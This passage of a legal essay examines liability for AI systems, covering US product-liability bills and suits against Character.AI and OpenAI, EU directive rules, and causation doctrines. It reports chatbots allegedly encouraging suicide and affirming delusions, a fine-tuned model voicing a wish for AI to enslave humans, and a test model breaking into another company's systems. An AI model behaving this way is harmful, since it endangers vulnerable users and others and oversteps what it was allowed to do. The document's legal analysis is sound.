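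The Illinois bill's requirement about usefulness departs from the Restatement. Under section 2(b), a jury can accept a large loss of usefulness if the danger is large enough, but the Illinois bill does not allow that tradeoff. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that could train a model so that bad actors cannot use it to start a pandemic, but only by making it less useful for legitimate biological research. If the researchers' loss was significant, the pandemic's victims would have no design claim under the Illinois bill, however many there were.

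### Is a chatbot a product?

Neither bill is in force, so claimants have to persuade judges that existing product liability law covers chatbots. The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit brought by a mother after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months talking to invented characters on the app Character.AI. The company argued that software is not a tangible good and so cannot be a product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

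On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, allowed the case to continue. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that she treated the app as a product to the extent that the alleged defects were in its design rather than in the ideas or expressions it contained. One alleged design defect was the failure to check users' ages.

This line is easier to draw for an age check than for the conversation itself. If a chatbot encourages a boy to kill himself, the harm comes from its words, and the words come from its training. A claimant will argue that the training is defective, while the company will argue that the complaint is about the ideas expressed. Judge Conway did not have to resolve this dispute at such an early stage, and the case can no longer resolve it. Scenarica notes in *The Warning Label* that the case settled before any appeals court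 could review her decision.

Courts have also disagreed about whether other software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeals court that treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product in 2025. In 2023, a federal judge in California held that some features of social media platforms can be products, while a state judge there held that the platforms are not. The state judge still allowed negligence claims, which do not require a product. In March 2026, a California jury accepted such a claim and found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts.

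The 2026 rulings on chatbots have mostly concerned procedure. In February, a San Francisco court issued an order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) that only coordinates twelve lawsuits against OpenAI. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs claim, among other things, that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market with a "sycophantic design" that reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. But he was deciding whether a parallel state case should block the suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

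OpenAI still denies that ChatGPT is a product. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a Florida federal court, partly on this ground, to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. More courts will face the issue soon. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 new complaints in two days of October, eight from state attorneys general.

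### What counts as another design for a foundation model?

An expert can point to a part of a table saw and replace it. The billions of numbers inside a foundation model are different, because developers don't choose them individually but set up a training process that finds them. The National Law Review reports that this gives the defence an argument that there is no design choice for the claimant to criticise, since nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming.

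This argument is weaker than it seems, because an engineer can compare two versions of a model without knowing why either behaves as it does. If one version gives a dangerous answer in 40 of 1,000 trial conversations and a second does so in two, that is good evidence that the second is safer. Product liability cases about drugs are similar, since doctors often know that one drug has fewer side effects than another before they know why.

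A claimant can also point to alternative designs that leave the model itself unchanged. The developer could have changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. It could also have added a filter that blocks dangerous answers, a second model that monitors for signs of danger, or a check on users' ages. Ramakrishnan accepts that a system prompt telling a model to please its users is plausibly part of the model's design.

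He thinks the word "design" doesn't fit other precautions well. Suppose a monitoring system flags a user who is planning a cyberattack, but the employee who should review the warning never opens it. The software worked, so redesigning it would not address the problem. Or suppose the developer tested the model too little and released it without discovering that it encouraged delusions. The complaint is then about testing, and asking a jury to imagine "an alternative design" may confuse them. The claimant can usually add a negligence claim, but California courts have sometimes held that a company cannot have been negligent in designing a product that was not defective.

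The Illinois bill deals with part of this problem through its definition of alternatives. They include a different "method of development", which covers the choice of training data, testing, auditing and fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model's behaviour). They also include a different "product release", meaning how the developer makes the system available. A claimant could therefore argue that the developer should have released a dangerous model only to vetted customers.

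Releasing the model six months later is harder to classify. If the developer would have used the time to add a safeguard, the safeguard is the alternative design, and the claimant has to show that it was feasible at the time of the actual release. If the developer would have released the same model, the delay would only have postponed the danger.

An alternative design must still give users a product, so withholding the model does not count as one. A model that is very useful, very dangerous and impossible to safeguard can therefore pass the risk-utility test. Its developer may still be liable in negligence for deciding to release it, as *Lance v. Wyeth* held that the maker of a diet drug could be.

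### A chatbot that can end the conversation

Suppose a man talks to a chatbot about suicide for hours every night and then seriously injures himself. His lawyers say that a safer chatbot would have ended the conversations and referred him to a crisis line. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a similar complaint against OpenAI by Adam Raine's parents, who allege that ChatGPT failed to disengage. The court had not ruled on that allegation by February 2026.

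Feasibility would be easy to prove. Chatbot companies already run software that looks for signs of self-harm, and the Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI's own software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages. Ending a conversation is also technically simple. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. Running a detector on every message costs far less than running the chatbot.

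The detector will sometimes be wrong, and its maker has to choose how readily it flags a conversation. Suppose the chatbot has a million long conversations in a month, each with a different user, and 1,500 of these users are seriously considering self-harm. That is 0.15%, the same share of ChatGPT's weekly users that OpenAI estimated in October 2025 showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The error rates below are invented.

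| | Sensitive detector | Stricter detector |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk users it recognises | 80% | 60% |
| Other users it flags by mistake | 1% | 0.1% |
| At-risk users whose conversations end | 1,200 | 900 |
| At-risk users it misses | 300 | 600 |
| Other users whose conversations end | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |

With the sensitive detector, almost nine in ten people who are cut off are not at risk. They might be novelists, nurses, or people mourning a friend. Because so few users are in danger, even a low false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct warnings.

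The detector can still be a good idea, because a false alarm does much less harm than a serious injury. Suppose that ending the conversation lowers an at-risk user's chance of serious injury by half a percentage point, and that a court values such an injury at $5 million. Each correct ending is then worth $25,000. The stricter detector provides $22.5 million of benefit for about 1,000 mistakes, so it is worth having unless the average mistake costs a user more than $22,500. A novelist who loses an evening's work loses far less than that.

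The sensitive detector ends another 300 at-risk conversations, a benefit worth $7.5 million, but makes about 9,000 more mistakes. The extra sensitivity is worthwhile only if the average mistake does less than about $830 of harm. This is a closer call, particularly if many of the people cut off are lonely or mildly depressed and lose something that was helping them. But the man's lawyers only need to show that a chatbot with some reasonable detector, not necessarily the best one, would have been safer, and that leaving the detector out was unreasonable.

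The main difficulty is the assumption that ending the conversation lowers a despairing man's risk by half a percentage point. He may feel rejected when the chatbot ends it. If that raises his risk by half a point instead, the stricter detector does $22.5 million of harm, not counting its effect on novelists. Anthropic seems to have had this worry, since it told its models not to end conversations with users who might be at imminent risk of harming themselves.

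His lawyers would therefore do better to propose a different response to the same warning. The chatbot could keep talking but refuse to discuss methods, give the number of a crisis line and encourage him to call a friend. This would be less likely to leave him feeling abandoned, and false alarms would disrupt other users less, because the nurse could explain herself and carry on. A claimant can choose which alternative to put to the court, so a company cannot win just by showing that one alternative would have backfired.

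He must also connect the alternative to his own injury. If he described his plan openly, even the stricter detector would probably have recognised it. If he only hinted at it, he may be one of the 600 it would have missed. He must then prove that the different response would have kept him safe, which may be the hardest part of the case.

Under the Illinois bill, the jury would decide a slightly different question, which is whether the safer design would have made the product significantly less useful. Ending 10,000 innocent conversations affects only 1% of users, so the company could hardly argue that its product had become much less useful overall. But the chatbot might become almost useless to a novelist writing about suicide. The bill does not specify whether the loss has to be significant for users as a whole or for the few who bear it.

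### The case for treating AI as a product

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, is probably the most prominent defender of product liability for AI. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), she uses medical devices as her model. Regulators check a device before it goes on sale, but some dangers appear only after doctors start using it. Lawsuits reveal information about these dangers and give the maker a reason to fix them. She thinks this combination of regulation and lawsuits suits AI systems because their makers keep updating them after release.

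She would also reject the idea that a model has no design. In a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, she argues that a claimant can criticise the developer's choices at every stage, "from identifying hyperparameters to cleaning training data to testing models". (Hyperparameters are settings that control how a model learns.) The developer made these choices even though it didn't choose each number inside the model.

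The safer-design baseline also has advantages over the others. It works for an AI assistant that runs a whole house, even if no human does the same job, and for a new product with too few users to establish an accident rate. It can also set a higher standard than any human could meet. For example, if a competitor's robotaxi reliably recognises children in the dark, that is strong evidence that the developer's robotaxi could have done so.

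A chatbot that answers medical questions will sometimes be wrong however well its developer builds it. A no-system baseline might make the developer liable for all of these errors, whereas section 2(b) makes it liable only for those that a better version would have avoided. The jury also has to take into account the good answers that the better version would have lost. This is a sensible compromise for products that are useful but cannot be perfectly safe.

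### Side effects, bystanders and models that nobody sells

Changing a model to prevent one injury can also change its behaviour in unrelated conversations. In a 2025 experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. The training examples were harmful, unlike a safety fix, but the experiment shows that narrow training can affect behaviour well beyond its subject. A claimant who proposes different fine-tuning may therefore be proposing a model that nobody has tested.

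Ordinary products have side effects too. Early airbags saved many drivers and killed some children, and a court can count both. Counting the benefits and harms is harder for a model that hundreds of millions of people use for different purposes. The court hears from the injured man but not from the people who would have received worse answers from the retrained model, most of whom would never know their answers were worse. This is a good reason for courts to prefer alternatives such as filters and monitors, whose effects are easier to measure because they leave the model unchanged.

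Ramakrishnan has a different worry, that product liability developed to protect consumers and still tends to assess products from their point of view. If a developer trained an image model to make less pornography, some users would lose a lawful use of the product, while people whose faces appear in fake pornography without their consent would benefit. Carmakers already tend to favour their passengers over pedestrians, who do not buy the car. He expects AI developers to have a similar bias towards paying users, which the law should correct rather than reinforce.

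This objection is only moderately strong against section 2(b) itself. The rule covers all foreseeable risks, and courts have for decades let injured bystanders sue. The AI LEAD Act also allows claims by people who never bought the system. The objection has more force against the Illinois bill, because under that bill a loss of usefulness to legitimate users can defeat a claim by anyone else. It is stronger still where courts ask what safety consumers expect. U.S. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

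Product liability has a larger gap, because it applies only to things that a company sells or distributes. When an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI had not supplied that model to anyone. Ramakrishnan also imagines a developer that uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on internet forums. The model confirms a stranger's delusions about his brother, and the stranger attacks the brother. The brother has no product claim, but he would have one if the company had sold the same model to someone else. Product liability also would not cover a model that thieves stole because its developer had stored it carelessly. Negligence law can cover all of these cases.

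Legislators could extend product liability to models that a company only uses itself, and the AI LEAD Act partly does so. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, defines a developer broadly enough to include a company that builds a system for its own commercial use. But the bill requires an alternative design that was available "at the time of sale or distribution", and a model used only in-house is never sold or distributed.

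## Asking what safety people were entitled to expect

If a smoke alarm stays silent while a bedroom burns, we know something was wrong with it without testing a rival's alarm, because its owner was entitled to one that sounds when there is smoke. On one view of liability, courts should judge AI systems the same way, first deciding what the injured person was entitled to and then making the developer pay for the shortfall.

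Under this test, the parents of the child whom a robotaxi mistook for a bush could argue that anyone crossing a street is entitled to expect a self-driving car to recognise a child. They would not have to identify better software, as they would under the risk-utility test. The company could not defend itself by showing that a human driver would have hit her too, or that its cars have fewer accidents than average.

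### The consumer-expectations test

American courts have used a version of this standard, the consumer-expectations test, since the 1960s. Under this test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. The claimant does not have to show that a safer design existed. Some states rely mainly on this test, while California lets a claimant choose between it and the risk-utility test.

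In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court confined the consumer expectations test to accidents that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Anyone who uses cars knows that they shouldn't explode while waiting at traffic lights, but few people know how far a car's floor should bend in a crash. A jury could therefore use the test for a robotaxi that drives through a red light, or for a chatbot that urges a teenager to kill himself. It would struggle to apply the test to a coding agent that overlooks a subtle flaw in a bank's software, because most jurors don't know how often a good agent misses such flaws.

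The test can also give the wrong result when the injured person is not the buyer. Ramakrishnan cites *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), in which people sued a fertiliser manufacturer after a third party turned its product into a bomb. A federal appeals court dismissed the claim because the plaintiffs could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. By this reasoning, the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack would lose if the model was as safe as its subscribers expected, even if it gave everyone else little protection. Ramakrishnan would prefer courts to ask what safety anyone could legitimately expect.

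### When the behaviour is evidence enough

The malfunction doctrine lets plainly abnormal behaviour serve as evidence of a defect. If a new car's steering fails on the way home from the dealer, the owner has to show that defects ordinarily cause such failures and that something else, such as a bad repair, was not the sole cause. She doesn't have to identify the faulty part or propose a better one.

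Negligence law has an older rule of this kind, called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not show what the staff had done wrong, but the court was willing to infer carelessness because barrels seldom fall out of warehouses without it.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to develop a similar rule for AI models within negligence law. He suggests two ways to define a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it acts much as a human agent would and does something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation held by its user or other people. The claimant could then put her case to a jury without expert evidence about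 how the developer trained or tested the model. The jury would be allowed, but not required, to find the developer careless.

Under this rule, a chat transcript could be enough evidence of carelessness in the case of the chatbot that allegedly confirmed a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him. The claimant would still have to prove that the chatbot's words led to the killing. Because the rule is part of negligence law, it would also cover a model that the developer used only in-house.

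The rule is more modest than vicarious liability because the model's behaviour is only evidence against the developer, which the developer can answer by showing that it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan also mentions a stronger version, in which the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

He argues that an egregious malfunction is strong evidence of carelessness, because the developer either neglected a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew of the danger and released the model anyway. He also points out that claimants may struggle to find independent experts, because many of the people who test frontier models used to work for the developers, and their organisations rely on the developers for access.

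But the developer may have been careful and the model may have failed anyway. Suppose careless developers' models encourage suicide in nine of every ten million conversations, and careful developers' models do so in one. If each group's models handle half of all conversations, careless developers account for 90% of the incidents. If careful developers' models handle 95% of the conversations, careless developers account for only about 32%, so a randomly chosen incident probably involves a careful developer. The inference of carelessness is therefore strongest for behaviour that careful developers can almost eliminate. For errors that persist despite good work, a jury should want more evidence.

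### Europe's standard

Since 1985, European law has based product liability on the safety people are entitled to expect. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) keeps this approach and extends it to software. It applies to products that companies first supply or put into commercial use in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched that day covered by neither the new directive nor the old one. A correction in May 2026 changed the date.

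Under Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product is defective if it does not provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that the law requires. According to the recitals of the adopted text, courts should ask what the public at large is entitled to expect, rather than any particular person. This avoids the problem in the fertiliser case. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product, its foreseeable use and misuse, and the needs of its intended users. A warning does not make a defective product safe, so a developer could not escape liability merely by printing "AI can make mistakes" under every answer.

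The directive treats AI systems as products even if customers only reach them over the internet. In the EU, this settles much of what American courts are still debating about chatbots. The directive also covers a company that develops software for its own use, once the company uses it commercially in the EU. The injured brother in Ramakrishnan's example of the unreleased sales agent could therefore bring a product claim there.

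Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning. Suppose a care robot learns to move faster because its owner is impatient, and then knocks her over. The manufacturer cannot defend itself by saying that the robot learned this after leaving the factory. Under the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A court can also judge safety as of a date after the sale, because a product remains under its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it.

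Under Article 7(3), the existence of a better product is not enough to prove a defect, which is an important difference from the American risk-utility test. Suppose one version of a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice about doses in 20 of every 100,000 conversations, and the next version does so in five. A patient injured by the older version cannot win just by pointing to the newer one. She must show that the older version was less safe than people were entitled to expect. In the recitals, the European Union justifies this rule as a way to encourage innovation and protect consumers' choice. Without it, every safety update could become evidence against the previous version. But a better product is excluded only as the "sole reason" for finding a defect, so a court may still consider it alongside other evidence.

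### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Article 11 gives manufacturers a state-of-the-art defence, also called the development-risk defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The defence fails if a university laboratory had published a method that would have exposed the defect, even if none of the company's engineers had read the paper.

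The development risks defence covers defects that nobody could discover, not known defects that nobody could prevent. Every developer knows that chatbots sometimes invent facts, even if none can stop it completely. A developer would therefore have trouble using the defence when its chatbot invents a safe dose. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge drew this distinction under the 1985 directive. Patients had caught hepatitis C from donated blood. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, but for a time had no test to identify it. The judge held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood, and that the defence did not cover a known risk.

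This partly answers Weil's concern about failures that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. In Europe, the victim of such a failure could win if the danger was already known, but she could still lose if the model did something that no scientist could have discovered beforehand.

The defence also depends on what was known while the manufacturer controls the product. Suppose a company releases a model in January, researchers discover in March that it tells some diabetics to skip their insulin, and a user follows this advice in June. The company could have updated the model after March, so it should not be able to rely on what scientists knew in January. The wording is open to some argument, because Article 11 refers to knowledge at the time of release "or" during the period of control. One recital mentions only the period of control, but another repeats the article's "or".

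Member states can keep existing exceptions to the defence, or create new ones for specific categories of product if the new exceptions are proportionate and serve the public interest. A country could in principle remove the defence for a category of AI systems. Finland's draft law omits the defence, while Germany's keeps it except for genetically engineered products, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026).

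The directive works mainly through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that only three had finished.

| Progress by August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
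| First steps, but no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were closest to joining the first group, and Reed Smith expected all three to adopt their laws in the autumn. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot use the directive itself against a private company. She has to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

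A chatbot launched before the deadline stays under the old rules at first. But under the recitals, a substantially modified AI system counts as a new product from the date of the modification, so a major update would probably bring the chatbot under the new rules.

### What if the answer had been true?

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. It also does not treat information itself as a product. In a 2021 case, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction, but the EU's highest court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. An AI developer might argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is also information. The claimant would reply that the software that produced the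 answer is defective. The directive does not clearly settle this dispute.

Someone who loses money because of a wrong answer therefore needs another kind of claim, such as negligence. English courts use a comparison in such claims known as the SAAMCO principle, after *South Australia Asset Management Corporation v York Montague* (1996), in which valuers had overvalued property for lenders. As *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* summarises the rule, a careless valuer does not have to pay for losses from a general fall in property values.

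Lord Hoffmann explained the principle with the example of a mountaineer who asks a doctor about his knee. The doctor carelessly tells him the knee is fit for climbing, so he goes on an expedition, where he is hurt in an accident that has nothing to do with his knee. With correct advice he would have stayed at home, so the doctor's mistake is a but-for cause of the injury. But the doctor is not liable for it, because if the knee had really been fit, the mountaineer would have gone anyway and had the same accident.

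Let *A* be the claimant's actual loss, *R* the loss she would have suffered if she had received the right answer, and *T* the loss she would have suffered if the wrong answer had been true. In simple cases, she recovers

min(*A* − *R*, *A* − *T*)

Suppose a woman with £100,000 in savings asks a bank's AI assistant whether she can leave an investment fund at any time without a charge. It says yes, but the fund charges £12,000. She invests, the fund loses £30,000, and she withdraws with £58,000. She would have kept her savings where they were if the assistant had told her about the charge, but she would still have lost £30,000 in the market if there had been no charge. Assuming the bank owed her a duty of care and was careless, it has to pay only the £12,000.

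Suppose a man asks an AI medical assistant about a mole. The assistant says the mole is harmless, but the mole is cancerous, and the delay in treatment raises his total losses from £20,000 to £150,000.

| | Investment fund | Mole |
|---|---|---|
| Actual loss (*A*) | £42,000 | £150,000 |
| Loss with the right answer (*R*) | £0 | £20,000 |
| Loss if the wrong answer had been true (*T*) | £30,000 | £0 |
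| Compensation | £12,000 | £130,000 |

If the mole had really been harmless, the man would have lost nothing. But he was entitled only to a careful answer, so the company does not owe him the £20,000 that the cancer would have cost him anyway. The SAAMCO comparison limits what the but-for test would allow but does not replace that test.

The UK's highest court restated the principle in two judgments on 18 June 2021. In one, *Khan (Respondent) v Meadows (Appellant)* (2021), a woman had asked whether she carried the gene for haemophilia. After the wrong kind of blood test, Dr Khan led her to believe that she did not. Her son was born with haemophilia and also had autism, which was unrelated. If she had been told that she carried the gene, she would have ended the pregnancy, so the but-for test covered the cost of both conditions, which the parties agreed was £9 million. The High Court awarded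 all of it, but the Court of Appeal cut the award to £1.4 million, for the haemophilia alone. The UK Supreme Court dismissed the mother's appeal because, if Dr Khan's advice had been true and the mother had not carried the gene, the child would still have had autism.

The other case, *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton*, shows why the comparison cannot be applied mechanically. An auditor wrongly advised a small lender that it could use an accounting method that kept changes in the value of certain interest-rate contracts from disrupting its accounts. When the mistake came to light, the lender had to close the contracts at a heavy loss. The auditor blamed the fall in interest rates, but the court held it liable because the lender had wanted the advice to decide whether it could afford to hold such contracts. The court halved the damages because the lender was partly at fault, leaving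 it with £13.4 million, as the New Law Journal's *Auditor sued for hedge accounting losses* (2021) reported. According to 7KBW's *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP [2021] UKSC 20*, the majority held that judges should start with the purpose of the advice and use the SAAMCO comparison only as a cross-check.

The purpose of the advice to the woman with £100,000 depends on what she asked. If she had asked whether the fund was a safe place for money she would need next year, protecting her from a fall in the market would have been part of that purpose, and the bank might owe her the full £42,000. A human adviser usually agrees in advance what the advice is for, but with a general-purpose assistant, a court may have to work this out from a long conversation in which the user described her retirement plans on Monday and on Friday asked only about the charge.

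The principle covers physical injury too, but Mondaq's *What is the scope of duty in clinical and other professional negligence* notes that courts seldom need the comparison in medical cases. A surgeon who operates carelessly, or a doctor who prescribes the wrong drug, is plainly responsible for the physical harm that follows. By analogy, responsibility should be easier to establish for an AI agent that orders the drug than for an assistant that answers one question about it.

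### Where do the expectations come from?

The entitlement view handles many cases with backup causes well. Suppose a robotaxi runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, and the car behind would have hit him a second later anyway. The pedestrian was entitled to cross without the robotaxi hitting him, so the second car does not reduce the shortfall from what he was entitled to. Some formal definitions of harm from computer science similarly compare a person's outcome with a fixed default level of well-being.

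The view works less well for information. Suppose a man asks an assistant whether a mushroom is edible, but he has already decided to eat it because a friend told him it was safe. The assistant wrongly agrees, and he becomes ill. If a court measured his loss only against a world in which the mushroom was edible, the developer would pay for an illness that the right answer would not have prevented. The man was entitled to a careful answer, but to measure what he lost by not getting one, the court still has to ask what he would have done with it.

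A larger difficulty is deciding what safety people are entitled to expect. Sometimes the law provides an answer, such as a speed limit near a school. If a company advertises that its car detects children in the dark, a court may fairly hold it to that promise. Many AI systems are covered by neither a precise rule nor a clear promise, so courts are likely to look at what people or competing products can do.

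In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), hundreds of patients sued over a metal-on-metal artificial hip under the British law that implemented the 1985 directive. To decide what level of safety the public was entitled to expect, the judge largely compared the hip's replacement rate with that of established alternatives. The patients lost because they could not prove that the new hip was significantly worse.

A court could do the same with a medical chatbot, by comparing its error rate with a doctor's or another chatbot's. The entitlement standard would still matter, because the judge would have to decide whether the usual performance was good enough. In the blood case the judge decided it was not, even though no blood service could have screened out the infected donations at first. But the public knew little about the danger in that case, whereas most people who use chatbots soon learn that they make things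 up.

If courts measured only the safety people actually expect, developers could lower the legal standard by releasing unsafe products until users expected no better. The word "entitled" prevents this because a judge can decide that people deserve more safety than they have come to expect. The judge must then explain how much more, and the most persuasive evidence may be that a careful doctor or a competitor's chatbot would have given the right answer.

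## Harm that might have happened anyway

Some harm that follows the use of an AI system might have happened without it. A suicidal teenager may have been ill for years before he first used a chatbot, and a man planning a violent crime can look for help in many places. If a court compares the outcome with what would have happened without the system, it may find that the developer made no difference, even if the system behaved terribly.

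### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT presented itself as the only one who understood him, discussed suicide methods with him and offered to help him write a farewell letter. In their complaint, they called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. One of their arguments relies on the consumer-expectations test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

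The parents' *First Amended Complaint* blames OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions. Until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promoted or encouraged self-harm, which the parents read as a ban on discussing self-harm at all. The company then told the model to let distressed users feel heard, to encourage them to seek support, and not to "change or quit the conversation". The parents also say that OpenAI tested the model badly. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but only 73.5% in longer conversations.

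OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Adam had told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and he said that people he had asked for help had ignored him (Claims Journal, 2025). The company also said that it had taken reasonable precautions, and it blamed his "misuse" of the product, as PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reported. In a separate statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the parents had quoted his chats selectively.

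The case has moved slowly since. The Raines opposed joining the twelve suits coordinated in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The February 2026 coordination order also paused all of them until a trial judge took over. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated lawsuits before him, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The article mentions no trial or ruling on what caused any of the deaths.

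### When the victim was already ill

OpenAI's precautions are relevant to whether it was careless, and Adam's earlier illness is relevant to causation. An injury can have several but-for causes, so his illness and ChatGPT could both have caused his death. The illness defeats the claim only if he would have died even without ChatGPT.

A history of suicidal thoughts is weak evidence that someone would have died anyway. In 2023, about one in five American high-school students told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. Roughly one in 10,000 people of that age dies by suicide each year, so the great majority of those who think about it survive. But Adam's risk was probably much higher than average, and some teenagers with his history die without ever using a chatbot, so his history doesn't settle the case for either side.

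Courts generally hold defendants responsible for the full harm they cause, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. If a careless driver gives a man a knock that would only bruise most people, but his unusually thin skull fractures, the driver pays for the fracture. So it doesn't help OpenAI to say that the same conversations would not have harmed a healthier boy.

The parents' chances of showing causation depend on which fault they can prove, because different faults call for different comparisons. The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 accuse ChatGPT of "promoting, assisting with, or failing to discourage" violence and suicide, in Bernard and Hendrix's summary. If the fault was failing to discourage Adam, the court has to imagine ChatGPT referring him to help once more, and OpenAI can reply that more than 100 referrals had not worked. If the fault was encouraging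 him, the court has to imagine the same referrals without the encouragement. The referrals are then a much weaker defence, because the encouragement may have undermined them.

An old rule also treats suicide as the victim's own act, which breaks the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court said that a careless defendant could still be liable if he caused a mental condition in which the victim could not control the impulse to kill himself. A victim who could have controlled it was responsible for his own death. This rule does not fit well with a claim that a chatbot persuaded someone to kill himself, since a person can be persuaded without losing control.

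OpenAI will find it harder to blame earlier illness in some of the other cases. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. According to the lawsuit described by Focal News, ChatGPT raised dark philosophical ideas unprompted after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and he began to express suicidal thoughts only later. If the evidence supports this account, the company will need another basis for arguing that he would have died anyway.

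### When someone else commits the violence

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. One of the people suing OpenAI over the shooting alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss her suit. The company says that it could not have known what the gunman planned, and that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

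Even if the court found such a duty, the claimant would have to show that a warning would have made a difference. Someone at OpenAI would have had to notice the danger and call the police, and the police would have had to find the gunman and stop him in time. If the fault was encouragement, the court would instead ask whether he would have gone ahead without it, which is hard to know because he may already have made up his mind.

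The gunman's own guilt does not automatically protect OpenAI from liability. Someone who hands his car keys to an obviously drunk friend can be liable for the crash, because the risk of the friend driving badly is what made it careless to hand them over. But judges limit this principle for ordinary commerce. According to a Restatement comment that Ramakrishnan quotes, courts have held that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences, even though some customers will foreseeably drive badly.

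AI companies may find it unusually hard to argue that misuse was unforeseeable, because they have warned about it so often. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect claimants to read those warnings to juries. A general warning that criminals may misuse a model is good evidence that the developer should have built safeguards, but poor evidence that it knew what a particular user was going to do.

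After a man killed his mother and then himself, their estates brought separate suits, as The Answer San Diego describes. He is the victim in his own estate's suit, but in hers he is the wrongdoer who came between the chatbot and the victim. A court could find that ChatGPT's encouragement of his delusions was a but-for cause of both deaths and still treat the two claims differently, because her death was a homicide and his was a suicide.

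### Two fires and one house

Suppose two careless campers light separate fires on opposite sides of a house. The fires reach it at the same moment, and either would have burned it down alone. Under the but-for test, neither camper caused the damage, because the other's fire would have destroyed the house anyway. The owner would recover nothing, although she would have recovered everything if just one camper had been careless.

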